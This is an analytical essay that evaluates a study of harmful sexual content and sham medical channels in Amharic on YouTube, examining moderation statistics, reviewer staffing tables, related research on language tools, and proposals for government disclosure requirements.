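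Research on migration helps explain Nigatu and Raji's concern. *Accidental traffickers* (2023) describes Ethiopia as a major source of domestic workers for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Lebanon and other countries in the region. It reports that these workers have poor legal protection and suffer extensive harm to their physical and mental health. In *Access to justice for Ethiopian migrant domestic workers* (2025), 12 of 66 women who had returned from Lebanon said they were minors when they migrated.

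A worker who lives in her employer's house may also find it hard to see a real doctor. *Community matters* (2023), a study of young migrant women in Hong Kong, found that they often hid health problems from employers because they feared being blamed, and 18 participants had never had a general gynaecological check-up. Their situation suggests why someone might ask a stranger on YouTube a medical question, though these women were not Ethiopians in the Gulf.

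A woman in that position who names her city in a public comment puts herself at risk. Other people in the same threads were offering addresses and making sexual threats, and some of the channels invited viewers to contact them privately by phone or Telegram. Nigatu and Raji do not report that anyone was harmed this way, but a study of public comments would be unlikely to detect such harm.

Nigatu and Raji suggest that charities working with women, children and migrant workers run training or awareness campaigns on using platforms like YouTube safely. A campaign could warn people not to post their location or phone number, and explain that neither "Dr." in a channel's name nor a verification tick proves that someone is medically qualified. It would do less for the person who asked about a medical condition and needed a qualified person to answer. Charities could help more by also providing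 reliable sexual health information in Amharic that a domestic worker can use privately on her phone.

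## Whether the findings show that YouTube neglects Amharic speakers

Nigatu and Raji conclude that their results "indicate weak moderation efforts" in low-resourced languages. YouTube's rules ban the kind of sexual content they studied, but they argue that Amharic videos breaking those rules stay on the platform, and that search and recommendations bring the videos to more viewers. They add that software handles Amharic badly and that few reviewers can read it. YouTube therefore fails to enforce its rules for Amharic speakers, and uploaders seem to exploit this.

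Nigatu and Raji's best supported claim is that videos that violate YouTube's policies stay up. They base it on their own interviews and searches, though some of Nigatu's labels are open to dispute. They also have good evidence that YouTube promotes these videos in search results. Their evidence that it recommends them is weaker, because they collected recommendations only after opening a sexual video.

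The claims about software and reviewers come from research on language technology and a staffing table published by Google, neither of which measures how YouTube handles Amharic. Nigatu and Raji's own data provide only indirect evidence about this, from uploaders who hid explicit Amharic behind harmless pictures or English descriptions.

Neglect is also harder to show than failure, because YouTube could work hard on Amharic and still miss many videos. A charge of neglect needs evidence that YouTube gives the language too little attention. The verified "Dr." channel comes closest to such evidence, because YouTube reviews channels before giving them a badge, but it is only one channel.

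### YouTube's figures

YouTube's best evidence is its violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking its guidelines, excluding spam. Google's *EU DSA Report* (2023) gives the rate as 0.09–0.10% for April to June 2023, or 9 to 10 views in every 10,000. YouTube calculates it by sampling views and having reviewers judge whether the videos break the guidelines.

This is more informative than a count of removals, such as the 20.7 million videos that Google's *Transparency Center* lists for the second half of 2025, because that count leaves out whatever YouTube missed. The share of flagged content that Google detected itself, 91.3%, has the same weakness. It covers only content that somebody found, so it could stay high even if nobody found most of the violations in Amharic.

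Nigatu and Raji reply that it is unclear which languages the estimate of 9 to 10 views per 10,000 covers. Google describes the rate as global and gives no breakdown by language. The reply is strong because a global rate can be low even when the rate is very high in a language that accounts for few views. Suppose, for illustration, that Amharic videos receive one in every 1,000 views on YouTube and that 5% of those views go to violating videos. Amharic viewers would then encounter violations about 50 times as often as the average viewer, but Amharic would add only 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 to the global rate, or half a view per 10,000.

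The method could also miss violations in Amharic. Google does not say whether someone who understands Amharic checks the Amharic videos in the sample. A reviewer who doesn't understand the language might miss a sex story read aloud over unrelated footage. The rate also counts only views, so it leaves out explicit thumbnails that a woman sees in her search results and scrolls past.

More recent figures are higher. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives 10 to 12 violating views per 10,000 for the first quarter of 2025 and 14 to 15 for the second. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling late in the first quarter, and in *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* Google attributes a slight increase in the rate to that, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean that enforcement got worse. Like the earlier figures,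 they are global and don't give a rate for Amharic.

### How many reviewers read Amharic

Nigatu and Raji write that 89.2% of YouTube's human moderators work in English. They calculated this from the staffing table in Google's 2023 report, which lists 16,974 reviewers, 15,142 of them for English. They also write that 363 "non-English moderators", or 2.1%, work in a language other than Spanish, Portuguese, French, German or Italian. The count is correct, but 363 is 2.1% of all the reviewers listed and about 20% of the non-English ones.

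The larger problem is that, for each official language of the European Union, the table counts people who reviewed at least ten YouTube videos posted in that language during the first half of 2023. Google warns that these figures do not show how many reviewers speak each language, because some use translation tools. It also warns against adding the figures up, since the same person can appear under several languages.

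Google explains in the 2025 report that it counted "agnostic" reviewers under English until August 2024. These people mostly review material that requires no knowledge of a language, but they also handle some videos whose language YouTube cannot identify.

| Reviewers of YouTube videos | First half of 2023 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 15,142 | 3,198 |
| Agnostic | included under English | 6,908 |
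| Spanish, Portuguese, French, German and Italian | 1,469 | 1,500 |
| Other official EU languages | 363 | 947 |
| Amharic | not covered | not covered |

The rows that combine languages are sums of Google's figures, so they count some people more than once. With that double counting, English makes up about a quarter of the 2025 total, but it would have made up about 80% under the old method. The 89.2% figure was therefore a poor guide to how many moderators worked in English, although Nigatu and Raji could not have known this from the 2023 report. Google has since published two more EU reports, in February and August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, so the staffing may have changed again.

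Neither version of the table covers Amharic, because it is not an official EU language, so YouTube might have no Amharic reviewers or several hundred. The table does show that YouTube does not staff every language it could. It lists no reviewers for Maltese in either year, and it lists none for Irish in 2023 and three in 2025. But these languages have far fewer speakers than Amharic, and YouTube may have had few videos in them to review.

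The change in counting is relevant to the study because Google gives "adult content" as its example of material that reviewers can judge without knowing the language. That is reasonable for a pornographic image, but it would not work for many of the videos that Nigatu and Raji found, in which the pictures were innocent and only the Amharic was explicit. If YouTube sends such videos to reviewers who don't know Amharic, the reviewers may well leave them up. Google does not say how it handles these cases, but this possibility is a more specific reason for concern than the 89.2%.

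### What a study of one language can show

Nigatu and Raji did not estimate how common violating content is, and they chose not to compare Amharic with any other language. They say they wanted to understand what online harm looks like in one non-Western community, which they consider worthwhile in itself. In their conclusion, they warn against generalizing too quickly and call for detailed research on particular groups.

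This is a good reason for the descriptive part of the study. Researchers who began with a list of problems from English-language YouTube might have missed the sham doctors or the commenters who appeared to be migrant domestic workers. People can also say that YouTube should have removed a given video without comparing Amharic with English. A woman who gets sexual content when she searches for a religious song has a fair complaint even if English speakers have the same experience.

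Nigatu and Raji also want to show how failures of technology for low-resourced languages contribute to the harm, and a comparison with English matters a great deal for that. If harmless searches brought English speakers just as many sexual videos in English, weak Amharic tools could hardly be the cause. Testing YouTube's claim of consistent enforcement also takes a comparison, because Amharic results alone could show that enforcement is poor, but not that it is uneven. The audit included English search terms such as "Doctor", but Nigatu and Raji did not use them to compare the two languages.

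The interviews give mixed evidence about whether harmful content differs between languages. One woman said that English content was censored while Amharic content was unguarded. But three participants, including the one who had searched for the religious song, also got videos in other languages and did not report any difference in the level or nature of the harmful content. They may not have watched enough of those videos to judge.

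The recommendations also fit poorly with an explanation based on Amharic, since fewer than half of the channels found through them posted Ethiopian content in Amharic. Some of the other languages may also have poor tools, but Nigatu and Raji do not list those languages.

Nigatu and Raji sometimes claim more than the study's stated limits allow. In their discussion, they write that Amharic-speaking users report being "regularly exposed" to violating sexual content, but they did not measure how often this happened. The more cautious wording of the abstract fits the evidence better.

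### Whether the problem persisted

Some later evidence about YouTube itself comes from *Into the Void* (2025), in which Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues studied searches for health information on YouTube and TikTok. They wrote questions about the prevention, symptoms, treatment and cure of 35 diseases and conditions, which gave them 219 YouTube queries in Amharic and 246 in Tigrinya, a related language of Ethiopia and Eritrea. They collected the top ten results for each query, 1,560 different results in all, and closely examined 40 of the most viewed videos.

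Searches about HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, returned videos about computer viruses and acid reflux, as well as sexual advice that broke YouTube's rules. A search about meningitis returned a video about the evil eye. Its uploader had added the names of popular television shows and politicians as hashtags. Nigatu and Raji had found that uploaders of sexual videos did the same.

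These results are useful because the researchers started from a list of diseases, which avoids the circularity in how Nigatu and Raji chose some of their queries. The YouTube sample also includes a video from 2024, so some violating material was still turning up in 2024 or later.

Nigatu and colleagues do not say how many of the results were sexual, and a query about HPV is more obviously related to sex than a query for a religious song. Nigatu led both studies, so the later one is not a fully independent check, although two other fluent Amharic speakers helped analyze the videos. Neither study compares Amharic with English.

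The study also suggests an explanation that has little to do with moderation. When few good videos exist on a subject in Amharic, a gap researchers call a data void, YouTube's search engine returns whatever seems closest. The Amharic for anaemia literally means "blood decline", and searches for it returned videos about blood pressure, which has a similar name. Better moderation would remove the sexual advice from the HPV results, but the person searching would still not learn about HPV.

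YouTube's scheme for marking reliable health sources could help with this, but Nigatu and colleagues report that individual health professionals can apply only from a short list of countries that excludes Ethiopia. Hospitals and government bodies elsewhere can apply, but may wait months. None of the creators whose videos the researchers examined closely had this status, though other websites confirmed that five were real doctors. YouTube's own procedures therefore offer Ethiopians less than they offer people in richer countries. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than the moderator figures, although it concerns health information, not the removal of sexual videos.

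### Whether language tools are to blame

Other recent research examines the tools, though not YouTube's. Chala (2026), in *From Detection to Counterspeech*, tested three classifiers (programs that sort posts into categories) on 838 posts from Facebook, X and TikTok, 470 in Amharic and 368 in Afaan Oromo. Two people had labelled each post, with almost complete agreement, and classed 597 as hate speech.

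The most widely used of the three classifiers, Google's Perspective API, does not support Amharic or Afaan Oromo. When Chala gave it human translations into English, it found only about a tenth of the hate speech. Classifiers developed for African languages did far better on Amharic but failed on Afaan Oromo. All of them missed hate speech more often than they wrongly flagged harmless posts.

The success of the local classifiers supports Nigatu and Raji's view that poor tools result from choices. If researchers with modest means can build a classifier that handles Amharic, a company of Google's size can too. But Perspective missed most of the hate speech even in English, so being able to process the language is evidently not enough. A classifier may also need information about which words insult which groups in Ethiopia, and translation can lose this.

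Chala chose posts from political pages and users during a period of conflict, and about 71% of the posts were hate speech, so the results may not carry over to sexual content. Chala also tested publicly available classifiers, not the software YouTube runs. Google makes Perspective, but YouTube does not necessarily use it to check Amharic videos.

Some TikTok users have apparently tried to exploit weak moderation of Amharic without speaking the language. *Hidden hate* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, describes 134 comments containing Amharic posted under videos in European languages between May and August 2024. In 116 of them, the user pasted a stock Amharic text next to a comment in a European language. The other 18 were translations into Amharic, and 17 of these incited violence.

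ISD reported 16 of the worst comments to TikTok, which agreed to act on five, declined to remove six, and did not respond about the rest. Five of the six it declined to remove explicitly called for genocide. Four of the six were in English, so a reviewer would not have needed Amharic to recognise them as harmful. ISD suspects that TikTok handled the reports automatically and that its software failed because of the Amharic text. That may be right, but ISD did not report similar comments without the Amharic, which TikTok might also have left up.

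The test shows that people believe using Amharic helps them evade moderation, as the uploaders in Nigatu and Raji's study also seem to believe. Sixteen comments are too few to show how well using Amharic works, and none of them was on YouTube.

*Think Outside the Data* uses interviews with experts in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua to address why companies might have weak tools. The experts blamed a shortage of data, but also companies that restrict outsiders' access to posts and invest little in markets that bring in little revenue. A former Meta employee told the researchers that the company's safety team had prioritised the United States because most of its revenue came from Western markets. Small firms said large companies were interested in their tools and datasets only if they were free.

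This is direct testimony that Meta allocated safety work by revenue, which is close to what most people would mean by neglect. But the interviews did not cover Amharic, and the participants from large technology companies worked at Meta, OpenAI and TikTok. YouTube also depends on advertising, so it may well have similar incentives, but the interviews cannot show how it responds to them.

*Think Outside the Data* also notes that companies rely heavily on captions, transcripts and subtitles to check videos. If YouTube does this, it would need good Amharic speech recognition to catch a narrated sex story. If weak language technology caused what Nigatu and Raji found, poor speech recognition may be the most likely way it did so. YouTube could easily confirm or deny this.

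### How later papers use the study

Some later papers cite the study for more than it can support. *Think Outside the Data* cites it as one of three sources for the statement that harmful content in the languages of the Global South goes "largely unchecked". Nigatu and Raji studied one language and did not estimate how much harmful content YouTube removes, so their results cannot show whether most of it goes unchecked, even in Amharic.

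Nigatu and colleagues use the study mainly for its method. They took their TikTok data from the same five countries, writing that earlier work indicates these are "best-suited" for studying Ethiopians and Eritreans online. Nigatu and Raji had picked the countries because many Ethiopians live there, but did not test whether others would have been better and did not study Eritreans.

### Whether governments should step in

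Nigatu and Raji recommend that government agencies and international bodies such as the African Union require disclosure from platforms. Disclosure would address the biggest gap in the evidence, since only YouTube knows how many of its reviewers read Amharic and how often Amharic viewers see violating videos.

The European Union already has a law of this kind, the Digital Services Act. It requires very large platforms to report on their moderation at least every six months, including their moderators' language skills, as the European Commission explains. The platforms must also undergo yearly audits and give approved researchers access to internal data. Google publishes its staffing table because of this law, and the table omits Amharic because the law requires figures only for EU languages. An African regulator could request the same figures for Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya. It should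 also request the violative view rate in each language, since a company can employ many reviewers and still enforce its rules badly.

It is less clear that Ethiopia's government should be the one to ask YouTube for the figures. The government blocked YouTube in 2023 during a political crisis, and it might threaten to do so again if YouTube refused to publish them. Another block would harm the women in the study more than the lack of figures does.

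An agency that could also request removals would be more dangerous. Chala describes rival Ethiopian groups organising mass reports against posts they dislike, and platforms treating these much like any other reports. A government could do the same to its critics with more authority. It might also have more power over uploaders than the channel locations in the audit suggest, because Nigatu and colleagues found channels registered in the United States whose owners appeared to be in Ethiopia, where the police could reach them.

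An African Union body would be a safer choice, provided it could require Google to release figures but not to remove videos. No single government would control it, and it could bargain for many languages at once. Google might find it harder to ignore than Ethiopia alone, though the African Union would still need a penalty other than blocking the site.
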